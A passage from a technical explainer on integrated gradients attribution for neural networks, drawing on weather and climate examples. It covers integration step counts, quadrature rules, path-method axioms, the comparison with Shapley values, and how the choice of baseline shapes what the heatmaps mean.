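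*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer steps to explain single values in six-hour forecasts from a weather network that takes in about 4.8 million numbers. Four steps recovered a median of 96% of the change in output for the 50 targets that the network had predicted worst, and 99.4% for a temperature forecast and 98.8% for a rainfall forecast during Hurricane Laura. With 64 steps, the figure was 99.99%. Four steps may be enough because the network has direct connections that carry the current state of a field to the output, which could make it close to linear over six hours. For some targets, more than 5% of the change was still unaccounted for, and Lucatelli and colleagues suggest eight steps for users with a graphics processor.

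The right number of steps therefore depends on both the network and the input. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), the largest gap for ordinary integrated gradients on a data set with 6,941 features was about 200,000 times the smallest. A step count that works on a few maps may fail on the next one, so it is safer to compute the gap every time, which requires only the network's output at the baseline and at the input.

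### Better rules for the same integral

The right-endpoint sum is one of several ways to approximate an integral. A left-endpoint sum takes the gradient at the start of each interval, and a midpoint sum takes it in the middle. The trapezoidal rule averages the left and right sums, which requires one extra gradient. For the one-input example, where the correct attribution is 1, they give:

| Intervals m | Right endpoint | Left endpoint | Midpoint | Trapezoidal |
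|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

The perfect scores are partly luck, because they depend on where the kink falls between the points. With the right-endpoint sum, going from 50 steps to 51 cuts the error from 0.04 to 0.02.

When the gradient changes smoothly along the line, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of an endpoint sum but divides the error of a midpoint or trapezoidal sum by four. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) bounds the midpoint rule's error by the largest second derivative of the gradient along the line, divided by 24m², where m is the number of steps. On a smooth function with a known answer, the midpoint rule's measured error fell from 0.4% with 5 steps to about 0.0001% with 300, in line with the bound.

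Gauss–Legendre quadrature sets both the positions of the points and their weights. With m points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. In the product example, the gradients 3α and 2α have degree 1, so one point in the middle of the line gives the exact value of 3 for both attributions, while a right-endpoint sum with five steps gives 3.6.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built a network for graphs, such as molecules, whose attribution integral can be computed exactly. It replaces each ReLU with the polynomial z + θz², where θ is learned. Each block can at most double the degree, so the output of four blocks has a degree of at most 16 and its gradient at most 15. Eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate a polynomial of that degree exactly, and the measured error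 was no larger than the computer's rounding error. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary network's on all five data sets. However, the design rules out ReLUs, attention and most of what current weather models use.

On a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant along the path until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. The error bounds for smooth functions therefore don't apply, and Gauss–Legendre loses much of its theoretical advantage, though a network with thousands of small jumps may still behave almost like a smooth one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) compared rules on three ReLU networks that classify small colour images. To bring the attributions within 5% of their exact values, a left-endpoint sum needed 137, 150 and 269 steps on average, and the trapezoidal rule needed 92, 92 and 223. These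 averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. On some images, the trapezoidal rule did worse than the left-endpoint sum.

### Placing the points where the gradient changes

Evenly spaced points waste gradient evaluations wherever the gradient is constant. Swain and Singhi start from an approximate upper bound on the error of a left-endpoint sum. Each interval adds to the bound half its squared length times the rate at which the gradient changes there, so the bound is smallest when the points are closer together where the gradient changes quickly.

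To find those places, they ran 200 images through the network with 128 evenly spaced points each, averaged the rate of change over all pixels, and searched for the set of points with the lowest bound. They used the same points for every image. For InceptionV3 with a black baseline, the gradient changed fastest at about a tenth of the image's final brightness, apparently when the network begins to recognise something.

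With 16 steps, the new points reduced the average error from 71% to 40%, and with 64 steps from 17% to 12%. With 128 steps there was almost no gain (6.6% against 6.5%), so the technique is useful mainly when only a few gradients can be computed. It also relies on the gradient changing at similar places along the path for every input. That held for photographs with a black baseline, but a weather network with a climatological baseline would need a separate trial run.

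Moving the points does not change the integral, as long as each gradient is weighted by the length of its interval. Some variants give parts of the line extra weight, for instance to suppress noise. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that completeness then generally fails, no matter how many steps one takes.

### Exact attributions for ReLU networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found a way to avoid sampling. Along a straight line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so one can solve for the α where it crosses zero. These crossings cut the line into pieces. Within each piece, the inputs to the second-layer ReLUs also change at a constant rate, so one can find their crossings the same way and divide the pieces further. The gradient is constant on each final piece, so summing one gradient per piece, weighted by the piece's length, gives the exact integral.

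In the temperature network, the eight first-layer units can cut the line into at most nine pieces, and the five second-layer units can cut each of those into at most six. The exact attributions would therefore need at most 54 gradients, about as many as a typical approximation.

Larger networks have many more pieces. The three image classifiers averaged 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 per image. Sotoudeh and Thakur found the pieces in seconds for these networks, but needed over an hour for very large image classifiers. The method also requires every layer to be piecewise linear, which excludes transformers. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend computing exact attributions for a set of test inputs to decide how many steps the approximation needs.

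### What the sum can hide

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact attributions to test the standard advice to add steps until the sum of the attributions matches the change in output. For each test image, they used enough steps to meet this condition, then compared the attributions with the exact ones. The mean relative errors on the three networks were 25%, 24% and 45%.

Errors in individual attributions can have opposite signs and cancel in the sum. A simple example is F = f(x₁) − f(x₂), where f is the one-input network and both inputs go from 0 to 2. The correct attributions are 1 and −1. A right-endpoint sum with five steps gives 0.80 and −0.80, each 20% too small, but they still add up to 0, the change in F. Swain and Singhi point out that, in general, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in F is a lower bound on the total error, so a large gap proves that the integration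 is poor, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it is good.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a similar result for a related method, which divides the change in output among routes through the network's units. On 1,012 images, the error in the sum was below 1% even with eight steps, the fewest tried. The lists of the most important routes needed 64 steps to overlap by more than 90% with the 512-step lists on the vast majority of images.

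A better test is to double the number of steps and see whether the heatmap changes. Lucatelli and colleagues compared attributions computed with m and 2m steps, measuring their correlation and how well the two rankings of input fields agreed. Both measures were already high between four and eight steps. In the Hurricane Laura example, going from four steps to 64 swapped two adjacent fields in the temperature ranking and slightly weakened a few attributions for rainfall.

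Computing the integral exactly does little to establish that the explanation is right. The previous section described a worthless method that assigns the whole change in output to one grid point, and its attributions sum exactly to that change. Exact integrated gradients also sum to the change in output from any baseline, including a badly chosen one, and even for a network with random weights. Feng and colleagues, whose attributions are exact up to rounding, likewise warn that exactness doesn't guarantee agreement with a known correct answer. Checking the sum can reveal that the integration used too few steps or that the output has jumps, but not whether the network relies on the right physics or the baseline suits the question.

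### Software and memory

Most users run an existing implementation. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, part of an attribution library for PyTorch, uses 50 Gauss–Legendre points by default and also offers the left, right, midpoint and trapezoidal rules. Seldon's *integrated gradients*, for Keras models, has the same defaults.

By default, Captum uses a baseline of zero, which for a temperature map in kelvins means absolute zero. It also doesn't report the gap between the attributions' sum and the change in output unless the user asks for it. The user can modify the function being explained, for example by adding a final step that averages the forecast over a box. Captum also accepts extra inputs that stay fixed along the line and get no attribution, which could suit a map of land height.

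By default, Captum builds all the points on the line and runs them through the network as a single batch. Memory use therefore grows with the number of steps, and a large model can use up a graphics processor's memory. A user reports this problem in *Gradient memory Issue*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, where the suggested fix is a setting that splits the points into smaller batches. This reduces memory use without changing the attributions, since the gradients at different points don't depend on one another. Seldon's version runs 100 points at a time.

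Forecasts several days ahead are harder, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values from every run of the model. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 runs, so a single point on the line takes about 40 times the memory of one run, and splitting the batch cannot reduce this further. Programmers can save memory by storing only the state at the start of each run and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, but this adds roughly one more forward pass. With 50 points on the line, one target would then take 2,000 forward runs, 2,000 backward runs and up to 2,000 recomputed runs, compared with 40 runs for the forecast itself. The response to the initial state probably also becomes less linear as the forecast gets longer, so 50 points may not be enough. Lucatelli and colleagues limit their tool to a single six-hour step and leave longer forecasts to future work.

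### Score or probability

A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and softmax then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for outputs between 0 and 1 and attributed probabilities in the translation example. *Integrated Gradients*, a page in the Xplique library's documentation, recommends using the raw scores. Feng and colleagues also use the raw score, because applying softmax to their polynomial would produce a function that is not a polynomial.

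Another reason to prefer the score to the probability is that its integral can need fewer steps. Suppose a network distinguishes heavy rain from everything else, and its score for heavy rain, relative to the alternative, rises linearly from 0 to 20 along the line. One step integrates the score exactly. The probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, almost entirely in the first quarter of the line. The estimates of this 0.50 increase from a right-endpoint sum are 0.07 with five steps and 0.45 with 50.

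But the score for one class can also mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If moisture adds 3 to the scores for both rain and snow, it gets an attribution of 3 for rain, although it does not make rain more likely relative to snow. To find out why the network predicted rain rather than snow, one can use the difference between the two scores as the target. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it compares the two classes and does not flatten as the probability of rain approaches 1.

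### Adding up attributions

Because of completeness, we can add the attributions of any group of features to get the group's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs −3%. A scientist adding up the attributions over an ocean basin doesn't need to weight them by area, even though grid cells shrink towards the poles, because each attribution is already an amount of the output.

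Many summaries add absolute values instead. Lucatelli and colleagues rank a weather model's input fields by "attribution share", the sum of a field's absolute attributions over the globe divided by the total for all fields. Higgs and colleagues add absolute values across outputs. This avoids the cancellation in signed sums, where a field that raises a forecast by 5 °C in one place and lowers it by 5 °C in another appears to contribute nothing.

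However, absolute values lose the direction of each effect, so their total no longer matches the change in the prediction. If one region has attributions of +0.5 °C and −0.4 °C and another has +0.3 °C and +0.2 °C, the first has the larger absolute total, 0.9 °C against 0.5 °C. But the first region contributed only 0.1 °C to the predicted change, while the second contributed 0.5 °C. The first region's 64% share of the combined absolute total is therefore not its share of the warming. Small random errors also stop cancelling, so a large region of faint noise can outrank a small region with a clear effect. Reporting positive and negative totals separately, as +0.5 °C and −0.4 °C for the first region and +0.5 °C and 0 °C for the second, avoids both this misleading share and the misleading zero that can result when opposite effects cancel.

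## Why the straight line, and whether the method is unique

Nothing in the proof of completeness requires a straight line. The same calculus works along any route from the baseline to the input that is smooth or consists of several smooth pieces. Let γ(t) be the position on the route, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The attribution of feature i is then

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes along the route. On the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula becomes integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call every method of this form a path method. They discuss only monotone paths, on which each feature moves towards its final value and never turns back. Their formal definition omits this condition, however, and the omission turns out to matter.

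### How the path divides the credit

The function F = x₁ × x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The gradient for x₁ is x₂ and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, so each feature receives credit only while the other is above zero.

- On the straight line, the two features rise together and get 1/2 each.
- If x₁ rises first, x₂ is still 0 at the time, so x₁ gets 0. Then x₂ rises with x₁ at 1, and gets 1.
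- If x₂ rises first, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

Lerma and Lucas draw the path in a square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical one. For this function, x₁'s attribution is the area under the path and x₂'s is the area above it. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 and 2/3, and other curves can give any other split. The total is always 1, so the sum can't be used to distinguish the paths.

The same happens in the previous section's example of moisture carried by the wind, where the straight line credited wind with 90 of the increase and humidity with 20. If the wind changes first, wind gets 80 and humidity gets 30. If humidity changes first, wind gets 100 and humidity gets 10. So the choice of path can triple humidity's credit for the same increase.

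### Origins in cost sharing

Economists studied path methods long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Suppose several towns share a water system whose cost depends on how much water each town demands. Dividing that cost among the towns is an attribution problem with a baseline of zero demand.

With the Shapley value, the towns join in a random order, and each pays the average amount it adds to the cost. The method behind integrated gradients comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), which is about games with so many players that each one is negligible. Applied to the towns, the method divides each town's demand into thousands of tiny portions, which join in a random order. When half of all the portions have joined, so has about half of each town's demand. The demands therefore grow along a straight line, and each town pays the marginal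 cost of each of its portions at the moment that portion joins. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) lists nine later works that derive this method from different sets of axioms.

Eric Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) characterised a wider family of methods, the averages of monotone path methods. A method belongs to this family exactly when its shares add up to the cost, each town's share of the sum of two costs is the sum of its shares of each, and a town whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing. As Lundstrom and colleagues set out, the theorem covers only smooth cost functions that are zero at zero demand and never fall when a demand grows, and only methods that never give a town a negative share.

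### The two claims of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues brought this theory to neural networks, using two further axioms:

- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two networks, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have the same value in the baseline and the same value in the input, they must get the same attribution.

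Linearity lets a forecaster who averages the predictions of five networks average their heatmaps too. It also means that the attributions for the mean temperature over a box are the mean of the attributions for the points in it. Symmetry rules out the two paths in the product example that raise one feature at a time, because each gives 0 to one feature and 1 to the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, part (b) of the sensitivity axiom, linearity and completeness. They gave no proof of their own but relied on Friedman's theorem, reasoning that cost sharing is attribution with a baseline of zero. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry, and for this they did give a proof. Its idea is to take any bent path and build a symmetric function that gets unequal attributions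 on it:

1. Let the baseline be all zeros and the input all ones. On the straight line, all features rise together. On any other monotone path, some feature i gets ahead of another feature j for a while.
2. The two features start level and finish level. So there is a stretch of the path where i leads, which begins with both at some value a and ends with both at a higher value b.
3. Let F be the product xᵢ × xⱼ, except that F stays at a² when the product is lower and at b² when it is higher. Swapping the two features never changes F, and along the path F changes only during this stretch.
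4. Draw the stretch with xᵢ on the horizontal axis. It runs below the diagonal from (a, a) to (b, b), so the area under it is less than half of the change in F. Feature i therefore gets less than feature j, which violates symmetry.

On the curve x₂ = x₁², for instance, a is 0, b is 1, F is the product, and the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. The function in step 3 comes from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. Lerma and Lucas had noticed that the function used in the 2017 proof has two conflicting values when one feature is below a and the other is above b.

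### Why symmetry does not fix the path

The repaired proof still depends on step 1, where all features start at the same value and finish at the same value. Lerma and Lucas point out that the symmetry axiom applies only to features that share both values. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom by taking the straight line whenever two features share both values and a curved path otherwise.

They construct such a method, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler one for features between 0 and 1. Each feature follows x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × tᵖ, where p = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². Features with equal changes move together, so the method satisfies symmetry. For the function x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), the straight line gives 0.25 to each feature, while this curved path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂.

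For a temperature map, the symmetry axiom has almost no effect. Two grid points rarely have exactly the same temperature as each other in both the baseline and the input, and even if they did, a trained network would almost never treat them as interchangeable.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping the two features' values in both the input and the baseline must swap their attributions. This axiom doesn't force the straight line either. A method could raise x₁ first when going from (1, 0) to (2, 1), raise x₂ first when going from (0, 1) to (1, 2), and use the straight line everywhere else. The two bent paths are mirror images of each other, so the method satisfies the stronger axiom.

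Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, which is still the simplest path that satisfies symmetry. But simplicity is a weaker argument than uniqueness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes paths adapted to the network, still cites the original uniqueness claim as a theorem.

### Why Friedman's theorem does not carry over

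Lundstrom and colleagues examined the other claim, that only path methods satisfy the four axioms. They first noted that "path methods" must include averages over several paths, because the average of two path methods that satisfy the axioms also satisfies them but need not correspond to any single path. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged that the Shapley value is one such average. Even a correct version of the claim would therefore allow a large family of methods.

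The more serious problem is that networks differ from cost functions. A network's output can fall when an input rises, its baseline need not be zero, and its attributions must be negative when an input lowers the output. Friedman's theorem assumes that shares are never negative, and this assumption rules out paths that turn back.

The counterexample uses the product x₁ × x₂ again, this time with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points, and x₂ is 0 at both points. The path goes around three sides of a square:

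- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0, so neither feature gets any credit.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, and gets 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls back to 0 while x₁ is 1, and gets −1.

The attributions are 1 and −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, as every path method does. But on a monotone path x₂ would stay at 0 and both attributions would be 0, so no average of monotone paths can produce this result. It is also a bad explanation, because x₂ gets a nonzero attribution even though its value is the same at the baseline and the input.

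Lundstrom and colleagues use the same distinction to correct another statement in the 2017 paper, that completeness implies part (a) of the sensitivity axiom. Completeness implies this only if unchanged features get zero attribution, as they do on every monotone path. On the three-sided path, the function x₁ × (1 − x₂) rises from 0 to 1 because x₁ has changed, but x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that the claim holds if it covers averages over all paths of limited length, including those that turn back. Without the limit, a method could average over paths that circle the square more and more times. Each circuit adds 1 to one attribution and subtracts 1 from the other, so the average may not exist. Lundstrom and colleagues also found the gap between costs and networks in two later uniqueness claims, both published in 2020.

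### Axioms that do single out integrated gradients

To repair Friedman's theorem, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called **non-decreasing positivity**. If the output never falls while features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution may be negative. The product x₁ × x₂ never falls on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the −1 above violates this axiom.

With this addition, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and part (b) exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. To prove this for a network whose output sometimes falls, Lundstrom and colleagues add a linear function steep enough that the total never falls. They apply Friedman's theorem to the total and then subtract the linear function's attributions, which they already know. The result extends to networks with ReLUs if the paths don't run along kinks.

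Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then narrow this family to integrated gradients in several ways. One uses **affine scale invariance**, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change in the input, the baseline and the model, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, as in the earlier conversion to kelvins once the baseline was also converted. The bent path with the exponent p fails because a change of 1 in one unit may be a change of 0.5 in another, which would lower p from 1 to 0.25.

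The symmetry argument depends on affine scale invariance. A change of units can turn any change in a feature into a change from 0 to 1, so the path between any baseline and input must be a stretched copy of one standard path, from all zeros to all ones. All features start and end with equal values on the standard path, so symmetry requires them to stay equal throughout, which makes the path straight. Stretching it keeps it straight. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only integrated gradients therefore satisfies both axioms.

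**Proportionality** requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. Suppose two people put $1 million and $3 million into a fund that returns nothing on the first $3 million and $1 for every dollar above that. The fund returns $1 million, and proportionality gives a quarter of it to the first investor and three quarters to the second. Integrated gradients gives the same split because a dollar from either investor has the same effect at every point on the line.

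Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and that its suitability depends on the application. It would suit a flood model that uses only the total rainfall over a river basin, where a millimetre of rain counts the same at every grid point. It is less appealing for features as different as wind and humidity.

**Symmetric monotonicity** compares attributions per unit of change. If a degree of warming at grid point A always affects the output at least as much as a degree at grid point B, for all feature values between baseline and input, then A's attribution per degree must be at least as large as B's. The axiom also applies to points in two different networks, and it requires zero attribution for any feature that has not changed from its baseline value.

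The last result starts from an assumption about polynomials. In a product of powers, with features measured from their baseline values, each feature gets credit in proportion to its exponent. In x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, for example, x₁ gets 100/101 of the credit. A continuity condition then extends the rule to functions that polynomials can approximate as closely as desired.

| Methods compared | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
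|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, part (b) of the sensitivity axiom, symmetric monotonicity; with ReLUs, also non-decreasing positivity |
| All methods that use a baseline, on functions with a power series | Linearity, credit in proportion to powers, continuity |

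Unlike the 2017 claims, these theorems are sound, but a reader will find each one persuasive only if they accept the decisive axiom in its row. The rule about powers nearly restates what integrated gradients does to a polynomial.

Symmetric monotonicity seems the most convincing axiom for temperature maps, because every feature is a temperature and it makes sense to compare effects per degree. It makes less sense to compare the effect of a metre per second of wind with that of a gram of humidity.

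Sarpong and Commey accept that the case for the method is stronger when several sets of axioms lead to it, but they object that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The objection applies to the first row of the table, which covers only single paths. The other rows don't mention paths, though they do assume that an explanation consists of one number per feature, measured from one baseline.

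Later work has mostly turned to related questions. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given path, a set of axioms forces the path-integral formula, which leaves the path as the only choice. *Interpretability*, a forum post, sketches a proof that integrated gradients is the only method that stays consistent when the coordinates change. The sketch relies on Friedman's theorem to get from the axioms to path methods, so it seems to need the same repair as the 2017 claim. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that a different choice of axioms may lead to a different theory of attribution.

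### Integrated gradients or Shapley values

The main alternative is the Shapley value. Switching features from baseline to input one at a time gives a monotone path, and the Shapley value is the average of the attributions over all n! such paths, one for each order of the features. It therefore satisfies completeness, linearity, part (b) of sensitivity and non-decreasing positivity. It also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, so none of these axioms distinguishes it from integrated gradients.

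Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so the gradient is always (1, 0), and integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley calculation switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the two orders. The first switch doesn't change the output, because the other feature is still 0, so the second feature gets the full 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

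Suppose a crop's yield is limited by whichever of water and fertiliser is scarcer, and water is scarcer all along the straight path. Integrated gradients then credits only the water, which is useful to a farmer deciding what to add. But the crop would have failed with no fertiliser at all, so the Shapley value credits the fertiliser too. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

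A drawback of integrated gradients here is that the credit jumps from x₁ to x₂ when the input moves from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99), although the yield hardly changes. The Shapley values barely change. But the Shapley value violates proportionality and symmetric monotonicity. In the fund example, it gives each investor half of the return because neither could have passed the threshold alone, even though a dollar from either always had the same effect.

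Integrated gradients needs less computation than Shapley values for large inputs. Changing the features one at a time, in a single order, requires a run of the network for every feature, or 10,512 runs for the temperature map, and estimating Shapley values requires many orders. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that inputs mixing baseline and actual values cause artefacts. Partway through an order, some grid points have their 2022 temperatures while their neighbours still have the average for 1850–1880, and the resulting map is unlike any in the training data. The straight line changes all points together, though its intermediate maps may be unrealistic too. An advantage of Shapley values is that they still work when the network's output changes in steps.

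The two methods agree on additive functions, which are sums of terms that each depend on one feature. A feature's effect then doesn't depend on the other features, so every monotone path gives the same attributions. The methods also agree when features are multiplied together but none has an exponent above one. In the moisture example, averaging over the two orders gives 90 for wind and 20 for humidity, the same as the straight line. The methods differ when the exponents are unequal. For the power in the wind, integrated gradients gave speed three quarters of the credit, while the Shapley value gives speed and air density half each.

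In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, attributions from different paths can differ only if some unit switches on or off between the baseline and the input, because otherwise the network is linear there. A user can check how much the choice of path matters for a particular map by computing the attributions along a second path, such as one that warms the northern hemisphere before the southern. If each of its two legs uses as many steps as integrated gradients, the second path takes about twice as much computation.

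## Choosing the baseline, which sets the question

The choice of baseline changes the total that the attributions divide, F(x) − F(x′), while the choice of path changes only how they divide it. An attribution always explains why the network gave this output rather than the output it gives at the baseline. The question "Why did the network estimate 15.4 °C?" is therefore incomplete until we choose a baseline, which determines the output that 15.4 °C is compared with.

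### The advice from 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that meets two conditions. The first is that the network's score at the baseline should be close to zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to nearly the whole output, so a user can read them as a division of the output without considering the baseline.

The second condition is that the baseline should contain no signal. A score of zero doesn't guarantee this. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from that image would partly describe the microscope. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. They write that random noise would also work, though black may show edges more cleanly. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. No sentence corresponds to that input,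 but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero reasonably represents an unimportant word.

The near-zero condition makes sense for class scores and little else. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) calls it an error, which came to light with networks that draw boxes around objects. Some of their outputs are box coordinates, which a black image doesn't bring to zero. Completeness holds whatever the output at the baseline is, so the paper drops the condition. Any input can serve as the baseline, as long as the user reads the attributions as an explanation of the difference between the output at the baseline and the output being explained. That seems right for regression in general, since a temperature of zero is no more neutral than any other temperature.

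### Black pixels

A black baseline has a well-known defect even in image classification. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no attribution however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a photograph of a killer whale that a network classifies correctly, with a heatmap that leaves out the black parts of the whale. A white baseline would leave out the white parts instead, and any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

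This can do harm in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin because melanomas are often dark, so the heatmap would give no importance to the lesion that a dermatologist wants to check.

In a sense the method is working as intended, because the baseline stands for absence and a feature that equals its baseline value counts as absent. But black can also be a property of the object. Sturmfels and colleagues make the same point with a network that estimates a patient's risk from measurements such as blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, yet with a baseline of zero it would get an attribution of zero.

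They discuss several repairs for images. One is to make a baseline by moving every pixel as far as possible from its value in the original, so that no pixel matches its baseline. But this baseline resembles a negative of the original and still contains much of its information. A random image avoids that, but some of its pixels will happen to be close to those in the original, and the matching parts of the original will nearly disappear from the heatmap by chance.

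With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution, and the same problem arises with weather data. Suppose a network forecasts winter rainfall in California, and the tropical Pacific is exactly at its average temperature. This is useful evidence to a forecaster because it means there is no El Niño. But if the baseline is the average state, the tropical Pacific gets no attribution, because its temperature equals the baseline value. It would get some if the baseline were an El Niño winter.

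### One map, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues show most clearly how much the baseline matters in climate science. They used the temperature network described at the start, whose 80 simulations come from the climate model CESM2. The simulations follow historical greenhouse gases and other influences up to 2014, then SSP3-7.0, a scenario with strong further warming, from 2015 to 2100.

They then explained a single prediction, the 15.4 °C for the 2022 map of member 80, four times, changing only the baseline. All the baselines except zero came from member 80.

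| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average map, 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average map, 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

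With the zero baseline, the question is why the network estimated 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C. Nearly all the attributions are positive, and they cover the tropics and mid-latitudes. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that the globe can't be at 0 °C because of the heat stored at low latitudes. This seems generous, because the network never saw a map of zeros in training, and a weighted sum with a small constant term returns roughly zero for such a map whether or not it has learned any physics. The zero map also almost perfectly meets the 2017 condition that the output at the baseline be near zero, which suggests that the condition is a poor guide to choosing a baseline when the output is a temperature.

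With the 1850–1880 baseline, the question is about warming since the early industrial period, which is closer to what a climate scientist wants to know. The Himalayas now stand out, while much of the deep tropics fades. The high latitudes contribute very little, even though they warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary so much naturally that they are poor evidence of the forced signal, and that the network has learned to give them little weight. They also phrase the question as "which regions made 2022 warmer", which is risky because the high latitudes did make the simulated world warmer but hardly changed the network's estimate.

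The third baseline is only three years later than the input. The 2025 map has a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, but the attributions there are close to zero, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore it. This is the most informative of the four results because the baseline differs from the input in the feature that the network is supposed to ignore. The −0.3 °C deserves some caution. The network's outputs rise by about 0.04 °C a year between 2022 and 2070–2100, so three years of forced warming should account for only about 0.12 °C. The rest may be partly rounding and partly natural variation that the network failed to remove.

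The last baseline reverses the sign of the attributions, making them negative over most of the globe, because most of it was cooler in 2022 than it will be at the end of the century in this scenario. The leading regions are much the same as with the 1850–1880 baseline.

A linear approximation explains most of these differences. If the network were exactly linear, each attribution would be wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), with the same weights in all four heatmaps. For example, a tropical grid point at 27 °C that has warmed by 1 °C might have the same weight as a mountain grid point at 2 °C that has warmed by 2 °C. With the early industrial average as the baseline, the mountain point would contribute twice as much as the tropical one. With zero as the baseline, the tropical point would contribute more than 13 times as much as the mountain one.

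Mamalakis and colleagues repeated everything with Deep SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values by computing them for small parts of the network and passing the results backward. Its heatmaps were almost identical to those from integrated gradients for every baseline, so in this case the baseline mattered far more than the method. They attribute the agreement to the simple network and a nearly linear task, so the two methods might not agree on a large weather model. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same baseline for all of them. Comparing LRP or input times gradient, with their implicit baseline of zero, to integrated gradients from an 1850–1880 baseline would produce differences unrelated to the methods' quality.

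In a nonlinear network, each new baseline needs its own calculation, because one can't convert a heatmap from one baseline to another by subtraction. Subtraction does work for the totals, since going from zero to 1850–1880 adds 14.1 °C and going on to 2022 adds another 1.3 °C. It can fail for the individual attributions because going through another baseline bends the path, and a bent path can divide the same total differently than a straight one.

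### What zero means after standardisation

Most networks don't receive temperatures in degrees. Before training, programmers usually standardise each variable, which means subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

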